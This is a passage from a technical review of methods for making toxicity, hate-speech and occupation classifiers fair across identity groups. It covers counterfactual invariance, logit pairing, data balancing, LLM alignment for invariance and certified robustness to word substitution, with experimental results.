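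Users may also actually attack some groups more than others. A hostile author chooses both a target and an insult, so the insult is correlated with the group even though changing the identity term wouldn't change the insult. Veitch and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by assuming that no common cause links Z to the part of the text that Z doesn't affect, an assumption they name as their main limitation. If the group is connected to the label only through what the comment says, then by the same path reasoning a good invariant classifier should be calibrated for each group, but its error rates can differ between groups. Such a correlation also explains how the swear-word classifier can pass every swap test and still have unequal TPRs.

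Biographies fit the anti-causal graph more clearly. A person becomes a nurse and then writes about patient support, so the occupation causes the text. Counterfactual invariance to gender would therefore imply equalized odds, which supports De-Arteaga and colleagues' decision to compare true positive rates.

Chen and colleagues show that passing a swap test guarantees little even there. They trained a word-counting classifier on the biographies and set the weights of all explicitly gendered words to zero. Swapping those words then had no effect on any prediction, but the TPRs of men and women still differed for most occupations. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the classifier isn't counterfactually invariant if gender also affects which other words people use about themselves.

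The same distinction matters for tables of personal data. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) analyses a case in which women had a lower overall admission rate at a university, largely because they applied to more competitive departments. It proves that, without confounding, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in this case. Changing only the sex on an application form would not change the department, but the full counterfactual includes any effect of sex on the choice of department. A university could therefore ignore the sex on the form and still violate parity. Similarly, *CAFP* (2026) averages a model's predictions over both values of the protected attribute, and guarantees exact parity only if the groups are the same size and the attribute is independent of all the other features.

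### The right group metric for the toxicity experiments

Garg and colleagues measured group fairness in their toxicity experiments by equalized odds. They averaged the difference in TPR over all pairs of identity terms, and did the same for the true negative rate (1 minus the FPR). According to the theory, swap invariance should lead to equalized odds if selection on the label created the link between identity terms and toxicity. If prejudiced annotators created the link, the matching metric is demographic parity, and a larger TPR gap could even be a good sign. In the example with 20 mislabelled comments, the classifier appeared to miss half the toxic comments about group A only because it did not reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

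That doesn't justify every rise in the TPR gap. Garg and colleagues' most invariant classifier newly missed some toxic comments, and about a third of these had asymmetric counterfactuals. Missing those comments leaves people exposed to abuse, regardless of which causal graph produced the data.

No single group metric seems right for these experiments. If the labels are good, equalized odds is a reasonable main measure of what happens to users. Calibration by group would help show whether a score means the same thing for every group. Demographic parity would be useful mainly as a check on the labels. If careful annotators relabelled a sample and the shares of toxic comments in each group moved closer together, that would support the measurement error explanation. Without that evidence, a change in equalized odds after swap training neither confirms nor refutes the theory.

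Chen and colleagues' experiments on comments about men and women show that the two fairness measures can also reveal bias in opposite directions. An ordinary BERT classifier flagged comments about women 2.8 percentage points less often than comments about men, but changing a comment's gender to female made a flag 0.9 points more likely. Adding gender-swapped copies to the training data cut the effect of swapping to about 0.3 points, but the gap between groups was 3.0 points. Reweighting the data to balance the groups cut the gap to 1.4 points but raised the effect of swapping to 1.4. Neither method alone reduced both differences, but their combined methods did, so the two goals are compatible to some extent.

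### Where the guarantees end

All these results assume that Z shouldn't matter. In "That's so gay", the identity term helps make the comment toxic, so the association isn't purely spurious. A counterfactually invariant classifier may still satisfy a group metric, but it has to discard information it needs. Anthis and Veitch assume a purely spurious association throughout, and Veitch and colleagues need one for most of their guarantees when the text causes the label. Asymmetric counterfactuals are therefore a problem for the theory as well as for swap tests.

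Inferring equal group metrics from invariance to swaps is also safer than the reverse. A site could flag the highest-scoring 20% of comments about each group, using a separate threshold for each. Demographic parity would hold exactly, but any comment scoring between two thresholds would get a different label after a swap. Veitch and colleagues therefore describe their group conditions as necessary but not sufficient for invariance.

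Anthis and Veitch's theorems hold in both directions, but only because they assume faithfulness, which means that no causal effects happen to cancel out. This assumption is plausible for data nobody has tampered with, but much less so for a classifier trained to satisfy parity, since the training may succeed by making effects cancel.

Even the forward implication can fail for calibration. A classifier that gives every comment the same score is invariant, but if a larger share of comments about one group is toxic, that score corresponds to a different probability of toxicity for each group. The result makes sense for classifiers that use all the relevant information in the unaffected part of the text.

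According to *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), Rosenblatt and Witter showed in 2023 that counterfactual fairness always implies demographic parity, and that an algorithm that satisfies parity can be modified to be counterfactually fair. The first claim conflicts with the selection cases above unless the data are free of selection. Under the second, an algorithm that satisfies parity may not be counterfactually fair until it is modified.

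### Balancing the data

If a link between group and label causes the trouble, an obvious remedy is to remove it from the training data. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, study methods that weight each example by

P(Y) · P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

which makes label and group independent. If the groups with 30% and 10% toxic comments are equally large, each toxic comment about group B gets a weight of 2 and each toxic comment about group A a weight of 0.67. Both groups then appear 20% toxic. Dixon and colleagues had a similar aim when they added harmless passages containing particular identity terms.

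Balancing works well when the label causes the text and nothing else interferes. A classifier can then satisfy all three group metrics at once on the balanced data, because the groups have equal shares of each label. The metrics conflict again on data where those shares differ.

When the text causes the label, balancing can create a new link between group and content. In the example with prejudiced annotators, 40% of the comments about group A and 20% of those about group B are labelled toxic, though 20% of each are truly abusive. Balancing brings both groups to 30% labelled toxic. But half of the toxic labels on comments about group A are mistakes, so true abuse now makes up 15% of the weighted comments about group A and 30% of those about group B. A demographic parity penalty would have been right for the original data, but on the balanced data it would push the classifier to ignore real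 signs of abuse.

Schrouff and colleagues tested this with Amazon reviews, marking common words to create an artificial attribute and training BERT to predict helpfulness. They evaluated it on data where the attribute and the label were unrelated. Balancing raised accuracy on the worst-off group from 9% to 40% and cut the equalized odds gap from 0.54 to 0.06. Overall accuracy rose only from 56% to 58%, and combining balancing with a parity penalty made the classifier less stable than the penalty alone did. In experiments with images of digits, balancing also failed when a second attribute was linked to the label or when the label and the attribute jointly determined a feature of the image. Comments could easily have both problems, because ethnicity and religion are often correlated and an insult may be specific to its target.

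Balancing worked better in more recent experiments. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, combined hate speech data from two sources so that one source had four times the other's rate of hateful texts, then reversed the ratio in the test data. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst-off group was 51%. Balancing the data raised it to 61% when examples were discarded and 58% when they were duplicated. None of the 15 more elaborate methods beat 58%, and one designed to hide a text's source within each label, which is close to enforcing equalized odds, reached only 45%. Balancing also helped on Civil Comments with race as the attribute. These experiments measured accuracy on the worst-off group and included no swap tests, so the balanced classifiers may still have been sensitive to identity terms.

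## Training a classifier to give swapped sentences the same score

Balancing the data changes how often an identity term appears with each label, but it doesn't require a classifier to score "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" alike. Garg and colleagues trained classifiers to do this directly. They treated an identity swap as a kind of adversarial example, an input altered slightly to fool a classifier, and adapted an existing defense against such inputs.

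### Blindness, swapped copies and logit pairing

Blindness, the simplest method tested, replaces every listed identity term with the token IDENTITY. The input still shows that a comment mentions some group but not which one, so the classifier can't distinguish "That's so gay" from "That's so straight". The surrounding words may still reveal the group, since "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple" still differ in their last word after the replacement.

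Counterfactual augmentation keeps the identity terms and adds swapped copies of comments to the training data, each with the same label as its original. Because the originals remain, the link between "gay" and toxicity gets weaker but doesn't disappear. Training also treats each copy as a separate example. If two harmless versions of a sentence score 0.30 and 0.01, both count as roughly right, and training doesn't penalise the difference between their scores.

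Counterfactual logit pairing adds that penalty. A classifier's network first computes a number g(x) of any size, the logit, and then squeezes it into a score f(x) between 0 and 1. Training minimises

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ average of |g(x) − g(x′)| over the swapped versions x′

J is the ordinary loss, which is large when the score disagrees with the label y. The second sum is the penalty, and λ sets its weight. To save computing time, Garg and colleagues drew one random swap per comment instead of averaging over all the swaps.

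The ordinary classifier's scores for the two sentences about gay and straight people, 0.98 and 0.02, correspond to logits of 3.89 and −3.89, which are 7.78 apart. The penalty for this pair is therefore 0.39 at λ = 0.05 and 38.9 at λ = 5. The ordinary loss for giving a harmless sentence a score of 0.98 is 3.91. At λ = 0.05, getting the label right still matters much more than giving the pair equal scores. At λ = 5, even a pair that scores 0.50 and 0.69 adds more to the loss than that labeling error. The penalty is zero whenever the two scores are equal, whether both are 0.98 or both 0.02, so the labels have to determine the shared score.

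### Results on comments from another forum

Garg and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They randomly split the 47 single-word identity terms into 35 for training and 12 for testing. They trained each model ten times and averaged the results. They measured fairness on a private collection from another internet forum, where people mention identity groups more often. The last two columns are based on rates at a threshold of 0.5.

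| Method | CTF gap, harmless | CTF gap, harmless, held-out terms | CTF gap, toxic | TNR gap | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.165 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
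| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Strong logit pairing almost eliminated the gap for the 35 training terms but reduced it by only about a sixth for the held-out terms, where blindness had no effect. Augmentation helped surprisingly little, and on harmless template sentences it widened the gap from 0.180 to 0.226.

Strong pairing halved the gap in true negative rates between identity terms, so the classifier treated harmless comments about different groups more equally. But it widened the gap in true positive rates (TPR) by more than a third, so the classifier's ability to catch abuse depended more on which group a comment mentioned. With weak pairing (λ = 0.05), the CTF gap halved and both group gaps fell, although the drop in the TPR gap, from 0.082 to 0.078, is too small to mean much without a margin of error.

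None of the methods made the classifier noticeably worse overall, and all had an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964. Garg and colleagues measured the AUC on Wikipedia comments, where identity terms are rare, so it is only weak evidence that the methods didn't make the classifier worse on comments that mention groups.

The scores for individual sentences show how differently the methods reach equality:

| Some people are … | Ordinary | Blindness | Augmentation | Logit pairing, λ = 5 |
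|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Christian (held out) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Logit pairing gave the best result here, since at a threshold of 0.5 it flags none of the five sentences. Blindness flags four, including three that the ordinary classifier did not flag. Part of the reason is that the IDENTITY token by itself got a toxicity score of 0.54, whereas identity terms by themselves averaged 0.12 after logit pairing. However, logit pairing raised the score of "Some people are straight" from 0.02 to 0.14.

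### Why the paired classifier missed more abuse

The λ = 5 classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier had caught, 27 of which had an asymmetric counterfactual. It also caught 20 that the ordinary classifier had missed, none of which had an asymmetric counterfactual. The 27 misses are a predictable result of the method, because a classifier that ignores which group is named can't detect a comment that is toxic only because it names a particular group.

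That leaves 56 losses against 20 gains, probably because the ordinary classifier was sometimes right for a bad reason. Suppose the rest of a rude comment about gay people deserves a score of 0.4, and the word "gay" raises it to 0.7. The ordinary classifier flags the comment, but the paired one doesn't, because the word no longer raises the score. The word also makes the ordinary classifier flag harmless comments, so removing its effect raises the true negative rate and lowers the true positive rate, much as raising the threshold would. The number of toxic comments the classifier still catches then depends on their other words, which may be cruder in abuse aimed at some groups than at others. A fair comparison would also have tested the paired classifier at a lower threshold.

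Garg and colleagues tried to protect asymmetric cases by applying the penalty only to harmless comments, but at λ = 1 the gap on toxic comments was still only 0.029, compared with 0.241 for ordinary training. The network stores each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of two identity terms (1 if they point in the same direction) was 0.25 with ordinary training and 0.87 with full pairing at λ = 5. With pairing on harmless comments only, it was 0.81. The network had come to treat the 35 terms almost as one word, in toxic comments as well as harmless ones, because a word has the same embedding in both. The held-out terms benefited so little because the penalty never changed their embeddings.

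### The same methods with BERT

BERT represents a word differently depending on its context, so it could ignore an identity term in one sentence and use it in another. In *SenSeI*, Yurochkin and Sun (2020) tested logit pairing by training a small network to classify BERT's representations of comments from Jigsaw's competition. In each of ten runs, they trained with a random 25 of the 50 identity terms and tested with swaps among all 50. Logit pairing raised the share of comments that kept the same label under every swap from 62% to 76% and lowered balanced accuracy by about one percentage point.

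Group fairness seemed to improve too. Across nine groups, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 0.081 to 0.056, and that of balanced accuracy from 0.044 to 0.038. This is compatible with the larger gap in true positive rate that Garg and colleagues found. Accuracy mainly reflects the true negative rate because most comments are harmless, and balanced accuracy averages the true positive and true negative rates. In both measures, a narrower gap in the true negative rate can mask a wider gap in the true positive rate.

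On the *Bias in Bios* biographies, where Yurochkin and Sun did measure true positive rates, logit pairing clearly reduced the gap in those rates between men and women. The root mean square gap over occupations fell from 0.120 to 0.087, while balanced accuracy stayed at 84%. This fits the theory that invariance to gender should lead to equalized odds when the occupation causes the text. But the gap fell by only about a quarter, while measured sensitivity to pronoun swaps fell by more than 80%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from other differences in how men and women describe themselves.

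Yurochkin and Sun's own method, SenSeI, learns from examples which directions in BERT's numerical representation separate swapped sentences, and treats texts that differ only in those directions as equivalent. Instead of picking a random swap from a list during training, it searches for the equivalent text whose output differs most from the original's and penalises that difference. In principle, this can cover identity terms that nobody listed. On toxic comments, 77% kept their label under every swap, compared with 76% for logit pairing, a difference well within the variation between runs.

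Swap augmentation gave more troubling results with BERT. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on Civil Comments separately for race, gender and religion. Their swap gap compares a comment's score with the average score of its swapped versions. Each of their disparities is the sum of the groups' distances from the average rate. For race and gender, which have two groups each, this equals the difference between the two groups' rates. The numbers below are in percentage points, before and after augmentation.

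| | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap gap | 3.17 → 0.50 | 0.66 → 0.50 | 1.27 → 0.90 |
| Disparity in false positives | 0.50 → 5.88 | 0.03 → 2.00 | 5.77 → 5.67 |
| Disparity in missed toxic comments | 10.04 → 18.45 | 11.98 → 7.57 | 30.9 → 24.12 |

For race, the swap gap shrank by 84% while both group disparities got much worse. An auditor who used only swaps would have judged this classifier a success, even though the gap between its rates of missed abuse for comments about Black and white people had grown from 10 to 18 points. For religion, all three numbers improved. Accuracy fell by one to two points in every case. Wang and colleagues also tried five other ways of reducing bias in BERT, and none improved every metric for every attribute.

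### Fairer between categories, less consistent within them

The Dutch experiment by Bauer and colleagues gave yet another combination. Training on swapped posts nearly closed the swap gap on harmless phrases but widened it on toxic ones. Group fairness nevertheless improved a great deal:

| Training data | Equalized odds difference | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 0.53 | 0.38 |
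| Dictionary | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Likelihood filter | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| LLM with list | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| LLM without list | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The definition of a group explains much of the puzzle. Bauer and colleagues sorted their 85 identity terms into seven categories, including nationality, religion and gender, and compared the categories with each other. If a classifier flags a threat against Turks but misses the same threat against Germans, the swap gap grows, but the two results average out because both terms belong to the nationality category.

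Assuming that Bauer and colleagues computed these numbers on their template sentences, nearly all of the disparity left after retraining is in missed toxic phrases. Every category got the same phrases, half of them toxic, so if all the FPRs are equal, the difference in the share of flagged sentences (the demographic parity difference) is exactly half the difference in TPR. For all four retrained classifiers, the demographic parity difference is half the equalized odds difference, within rounding. For the original classifier, the same arithmetic gives a TPR difference of at least 0.2. The likelihood filter therefore probably narrowed the TPR difference between categories, to 0.11, and the dictionary method may well have widened it, to 0.36.

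On toxic phrases, the original classifier's swap gap was 0.31 for skin colour and at most 0.10 for any other category. After training on the filtered swaps, the gap was between 0.10 and 0.22 in every category, so the misses seem to have spread across the categories. If a classifier flags 89% of the toxic sentences in each category and misses the rest at random, the TPRs are identical, but two versions of the same sentence get different labels about 20% of the time (2 × 0.89 × 0.11).

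The retrained classifiers were also less likely to flag posts, as in Garg and colleagues' experiment. On real Dutch posts, the share of "offensive" posts that the classifier recognised fell from 91% to 81% with the likelihood filter, while the share of its "offensive" labels that were correct rose from 63% to 77%. That change alone would reduce false alarms on harmless phrases and produce more misses on toxic ones. The result is fairer when religion is compared with nationality, but people whose group is affected by the misses gain little from the classifier missing toxic phrases about other categories too.

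### Pairing only plausible swaps

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues designed the likelihood filter for logit pairing to avoid forcing equal scores on asymmetric pairs. They applied the penalty to both hateful and non-hateful posts, but only for swaps that GPT-2 scored as at least as probable as the original. They trained BERT with λ = 0.2 on about 27,000 posts from Gab and 11,000 from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, and compared the filter with Garg and colleagues' method, which pairs non-hateful posts with all their swaps.

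In this table, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR for hate speech. The spreads are standard deviations across identity terms, and the FPR is measured on *New York Times* text that mentions each term. The template gap uses logits, so its size isn't comparable to the CTF gaps above.

| Data and training | F1 | TPR spread | FPR spread | Template gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, ordinary | 73.3 | 38.3 | 6.6 | 1.99 |
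| Gab, all swaps of non-hateful posts | 70.0 | 39.6 | 7.7 | 1.98 |
| Gab, filtered swaps | 73.3 | 37.5 | 2.4 | 0.87 |
| Stormfront, ordinary | 78.5 | 40.8 | 11.5 | 1.16 |
| Stormfront, all swaps of non-hateful posts | 77.6 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| Stormfront, filtered swaps | 82.0 | 42.8 | 2.0 | 0.53 |

The filter kept or improved accuracy and cut the template gap by more than half on both datasets, which unfiltered pairing did not do. It also made false positives much more even across groups. The TPR spread hardly changed, and on Stormfront it got slightly worse. These TPRs are very noisy because the Gab test set contains only about 450 hateful posts, plus their swapped versions, for 77 identity terms.

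As a control for the filter, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also replaced identity terms with random words and penalised the difference in logits. On Stormfront this lowered the FPR spread to 1.6 and raised F1 to 80.6. Much of the improvement there may therefore come from making the classifier depend less on identity terms, whatever replaces them, rather than from the filter. Random words narrowed the template gap less (0.99) and lowered F1 on Gab to 66.5, so choosing plausible swaps still seems worthwhile.

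### Training without a list of identity terms

Most of these methods can adjust only for terms that someone thought to list. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, tried to discourage reliance on any single word. When BERT updates its representation of a word, it spreads attention weights that sum to 1 over all the words in the text. The entropy of these weights measures how evenly it spreads them:

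H = −Σ aⱼ log aⱼ

For a text of four words, weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17, and four equal weights have an entropy of 1.39. Attanasio and colleagues smooth the weights first, which narrows this range. They then average the entropy over the words in each of BERT's layers and train on

classification loss − α Σ (average entropy of each layer)

Low entropy now increases the training loss, which pushes the network to use more of the sentence. The researchers expected this to help because words that occur mostly in hateful posts tended to have low entropy after ordinary training.

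On English tweets about women, the average BPSN AUC over template sentences rose from 0.67 to 0.75, and the Subgroup AUC from 0.71 to 0.80. Performance on real tweets stayed about the same. Another method, which reduces the importance of listed identity terms, reached a slightly better BPSN AUC of 0.77. But the best argument for avoiding lists is that when Attanasio and colleagues removed just "woman" and "women" from that method's list of 24 terms, its BPSN AUC fell to 0.67, no better than ordinary BERT.

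Results on the other two datasets were less encouraging. In Italian, the BPSN AUC on templates rose only from 0.48 to 0.49, so the classifier still ranked sentences no better than chance. On a collection of tweets that are 88% hateful, the BPSN AUC on templates rose from 0.67 to 0.71, and the F1 for hate on real tweets rose from 70 to 92. But flagging every tweet would have given an F1 of about 94, so the F1 may have risen largely because the classifier flagged almost everything.

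Wang and colleagues later retested attention regularization on Civil Comments and found little benefit for swap fairness. The swap gap fell slightly for race, from 3.17 to 2.95 points, but rose for religion, from 1.27 to 1.58. The disparity in missed toxic comments between men and women shrank from 12.0 to 7.1 points. These results aren't surprising, since a network can attend to the whole sentence and still give an identity term too much weight.

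### Language models that write their answers

LLMs can classify comments without further training, so one can try to make them fairer by changing only the prompt. Wang and colleagues changed the prompt of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by adding an instruction to be fair. The swap gap fell for all three attributes, and for religion it fell from 3.32 to 1.71 points. The religious disparity in false positives dropped from 21.1 to 4.7 points, but the gender disparity in missed toxic comments rose from 3.7 to 5.2 points. Giving the model worked examples instead of the instruction widened the swap gap for every attribute.

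Training for invariance is harder when a model writes free text, because two answers can use different words and be equally good. To study this, Demir, Shen and colleagues at Meta built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race (Black or white) or gender (*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, 2026). An LLM sorted the pairs using a policy that domain experts helped write. In 1,737 pairs, both prompts should get equivalent answers, as with a question about cooking. In 379, the answer should change, as with a request for notable female or male filmmakers. These pairs play the same role as asymmetric counterfactuals in toxicity detection. In the other 466, the answers may be equivalent or different.

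Developers usually make a language model more helpful with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Demir and colleagues first trained a version of Qwen3-4B on prompts that never mention people, which made it nearly invariant but not very helpful. Ordinary reinforcement learning then improved its answers but widened the demographic differences.

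They traced part of the problem to the reward model, which gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. The average advantage was 0.243 for race and 0.236 for gender, and the white or male prompt scored higher in 69% and 74% of comparisons, respectively. A constant advantage does no harm in this kind of training, which only compares answers to the same prompt. But the advantage of the white prompt was 0.331 for answers the language model had written for white people and 0.153 for answers it had written for Black people. Half the difference, about 0.09, is a bonus for answers tailored to the group in the prompt. The bonus is about 0.15 for gender. Training on these scores therefore rewards the language model for answering the two groups differently.

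Demir and colleagues tried four remedies. The one closest to logit pairing penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. It did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but much less well on free text, where small differences accumulate over a long answer. A model trained this way described a "female change management executive" as a champion of gender inclusion, but described ordinary management tasks when asked about a male executive.

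The most successful remedy compares rewards instead of words. Let x and x′ be the two prompts, y and y′ the model's answers to them, r the reward, and τ a program that rewrites an answer to refer to the other group, for example by changing "she" to "he". Training then also minimises

½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

where E is the average over answers. Each bracket compares both sets of answers under the same prompt, so any constant preference for one prompt cancels out. Three LLM judges gave this method the highest scores for treating the groups alike, although their agreement with each other was only fair. The reward model still preferred answers written for the group in the prompt to rewritten answers for the other group, by 0.41 to 0.97 on average. All four remedies slowed the growth of demographic differences, but none brought the model back to its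 starting point.

In another experiment, Demir and colleagues also trained on pairs whose answers should differ, but applied the penalty only to pairs that should get equivalent answers. Garg and colleagues couldn't achieve this selective treatment with their small networks. According to the judges, it preserved the quality of answers that should depend on the group, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it. The method still didn't fully separate the two kinds of pairs. On multiple-choice questions that require different treatment, the model scored lower than one with ordinary training, and its demographic gap in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, was just as large.

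## Training for guaranteed robustness to word substitution

Logit pairing brings the scores of swapped sentences closer together on average, but some untested wording may still change the prediction. Certified robustness is a guarantee that no combination of replacements from a fixed list changes the prediction for a given text. There are usually too many combinations to test each one. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let any word in a film review be replaced by a near-synonym, which gave the median review 10³¹ permitted versions. The accuracy of their ordinary convolutional network fell to 7.9% when a program searched for replacements that would cause errors. For one negative review, changing "found" to "discovered" changed the network's prediction to positive. Training on four random rewordings of each review raised accuracy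 under attack only to 35.2%.

Merging all linked synonyms into one word, much as blindness does with identity terms, would be a simpler way to guarantee robustness, but it would also merge words with very different meanings, because chains of near-synonyms connect them. Jia and colleagues found that merging would put 19,122 of their 50,000 words into a single class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

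### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates a range that must contain the network's output for every permitted version of a text. In an invented example with one replaceable word and one layer, the network stores each word as two numbers, a and b, computes the logit z = 2a − 3b, and flags the comment if z is above zero.

| Word | a | b | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
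| foolish | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| silly | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

IBP draws the smallest box around the three words, with a between 0.5 and 0.9 and b between 0.2 and 0.4. It then combines the extremes that push z furthest in each direction:

highest z = 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.2

lowest z = 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2

In a deeper network, the next layer would take the range from −0.2 to 1.2 as input and compute its own range, and so on up to the final score. Here the range includes negative values, so IBP can't certify the prediction, even though all three words lead to the same prediction. The value −0.2 comes from a corner of the box that contains no word. Any prediction IBP certifies is robust, but it can fail to certify robust predictions like this one.

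Training makes the ranges narrower. With J as the ordinary loss and J_worst as the loss at the bad end of the range, the network minimises

(1 − κ) · J + κ · J_worst

If the comment above is toxic and contains "stupid", the ordinary loss is 0.26 and the worst-case loss is 0.80. At κ = 0.8 the total is 0.69, most of it from the worst-case loss over possible replacements. The network can reduce the total by moving the three words closer together or by relying less on the numbers in which they differ.

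With this training, Jia and colleagues' network was provably right on every permitted version of 74.2% of the reviews. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. The network got only 86% of its training reviews right, so it had lost some of its ability to fit the data. Making it deeper or wider didn't help.

Each layer loosens the range. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges become too loose to use with BERT, which is why researchers pair interval bound propagation (IBP) with small networks.

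### SAFER

For larger models, *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) treats the classifier as a black box. It replaces each word at random with one from that word's set of up to 100 related words, classifies the result, repeats this many times, and takes the most common label. It also trains the classifier on randomly altered sentences so that it can classify them correctly.

The guarantee comes from the overlap between the sets. If "stupid" and "foolish" have nearly the same related words, the random versions of a sentence with "stupid" are nearly the same as those of the sentence with "foolish", and the vote can't differ much. Let qᵢ be the smallest share of word i's set that it has in common with the set of any of its synonyms. Replacing words by synonyms can then change each label's share of the vote by at most

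q = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_L

where L is the number of words. The prediction is safe if the winning label leads by more than 2q. For example, with two replaceable words and overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90, q is 0.145. A vote of 80% to 20% is safe because the lead of 0.60 exceeds 0.29, but a vote of 60% to 40% isn't. Since the shares are estimates from a sample, the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

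On the film reviews, BERT with SAFER had a certified accuracy of 87.35%, while ordinary BERT's accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1% under attack. Accuracy depends heavily on the size of the sets. With sets of 20 words, a convolutional network had an accuracy of 88% on unaltered reviews but a certified accuracy of only 66%. With sets of 1,000 words, its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 68%, because so much random replacement destroys the meaning, and its certified accuracy was 65%.

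Longer texts are harder to certify. The median toxicity comment in the experiments below has 34 words, and the median biography has 72. If every overlap were 0.99, a 34-word text would need a lead of 0.58 to be certified, and a 72-word text could never be certified.

### Effects on group fairness

Pruksachatkun and colleagues tested whether these methods also make classifiers fairer, using the toxicity comments from Jigsaw's competition and the *Bias in Bios* biographies. They trained a convolutional network with IBP and BERT with SAFER, and compared five configurations:

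- the ordinary classifier
- the classifier with a method for reducing bias
- the classifier with robustness training
- robustness training with gender pairs such as "he" and "she" added to the list of replacements
- robustness training combined with a method for reducing bias

They tried three methods for reducing bias, all with the convolutional network. Instance weighting, from Zhang and colleagues, undoes skew in the data. HardDebias removes the direction that separates male from female words in the network's word vectors. Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to guess the group from the classifier's output, and trains the classifier to prevent this.

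They trained on 1.44 million comments, tested on 97,320, and compared several genders and sexual orientations. In the results below, FPED is the sum of the distances between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate, and TPED is the same sum for true positive rates. The equalized odds score is FPED plus TPED. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier is guaranteed to label correctly under any allowed word substitution.

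| Toxicity classifier | AUC | FPED | TPED | Equalized odds score | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.957 | 0.197 | 0.311 | 0.508 | 0.270 |
| IBP | 0.913 | 0.005 | 0.179 | 0.184 | 0.934 |
| IBP, gender pairs | 0.947 | 0.062 | 0.175 | 0.237 | 0.912 |
| Instance weighting | 0.955 | 0.196 | 0.309 | 0.505 | 0.214 |
| HardDebias | 0.951 | 0.221 | 0.304 | 0.525 | 0.404 |
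| Adversarial debiasing | 0.955 | 0.198 | 0.293 | 0.491 | 0.644 |
| IBP + instance weighting | 0.889 | 0.002 | 0.163 | 0.165 | 0.942 |
| IBP + HardDebias | 0.923 | 0.169 | 0.290 | 0.459 | 0.890 |
| IBP + adversarial debiasing | 0.920 | 0.192 | 0.281 | 0.473 | 0.901 |
| BERT | 0.914 | 0.290 | 0.263 | 0.553 | 0.950 |
| SAFER | 0.918 | 0.144 | 0.142 | 0.286 | 0.967 |
| SAFER, gender pairs | 0.968 | 0.176 | 0.171 | 0.347 | 0.917 |

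IBP cut the equalized odds score by almost two thirds, and SAFER by almost half. None of the methods designed to reduce bias lowered it nearly as much on its own. Pruksachatkun and colleagues conclude that robustness improves fairness and that combining it with bias reduction works better. In their table, the combination works better only with instance weighting. Adding HardDebias or adversarial debiasing to IBP raised the score from 0.184 to more than 0.45, which undid most of the improvement.

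The gains on biographies were much smaller. The test covered 91,917 people. Because there are only two groups, men and women, the TPED is the gap between their TPRs.

| Occupation classifier | TPED | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.131 | 78.7% | 11.5% |
| IBP | 0.127 | 74.3% | 70.2% |
| IBP, gender pairs | 0.104 | 74.9% | 71.1% |
| HardDebias | 0.106 | 76.7% | 7.0% |
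| IBP + HardDebias | 0.101 | 73.5% | 71.5% |
| BERT | 0.148 | 79.6% | 16.4% |
| SAFER | 0.134 | 74.4% | 72.6% |
| SAFER, gender pairs | 0.097 | 76.1% | 73.3% |

IBP reduced the gap by 3% and accuracy by 6%. This is hardly evidence of greater fairness, because a classifier that recognises fewer people overall tends to have a smaller gap. SAFER did slightly better, but without margins of error it's hard to say whether either change is real.

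### Why gender pairs helped in one task and not the other

On biographies, adding the gender pairs reduced the gap by 21% with IBP and 34% with SAFER, compared with the ordinary classifiers, and accuracy fell less than it did without the pairs. The theory about causal direction predicts this result for biographies. But the guarantee may not be necessary, since HardDebias on its own reached almost the same TPED as IBP with gender pairs and was more accurate.

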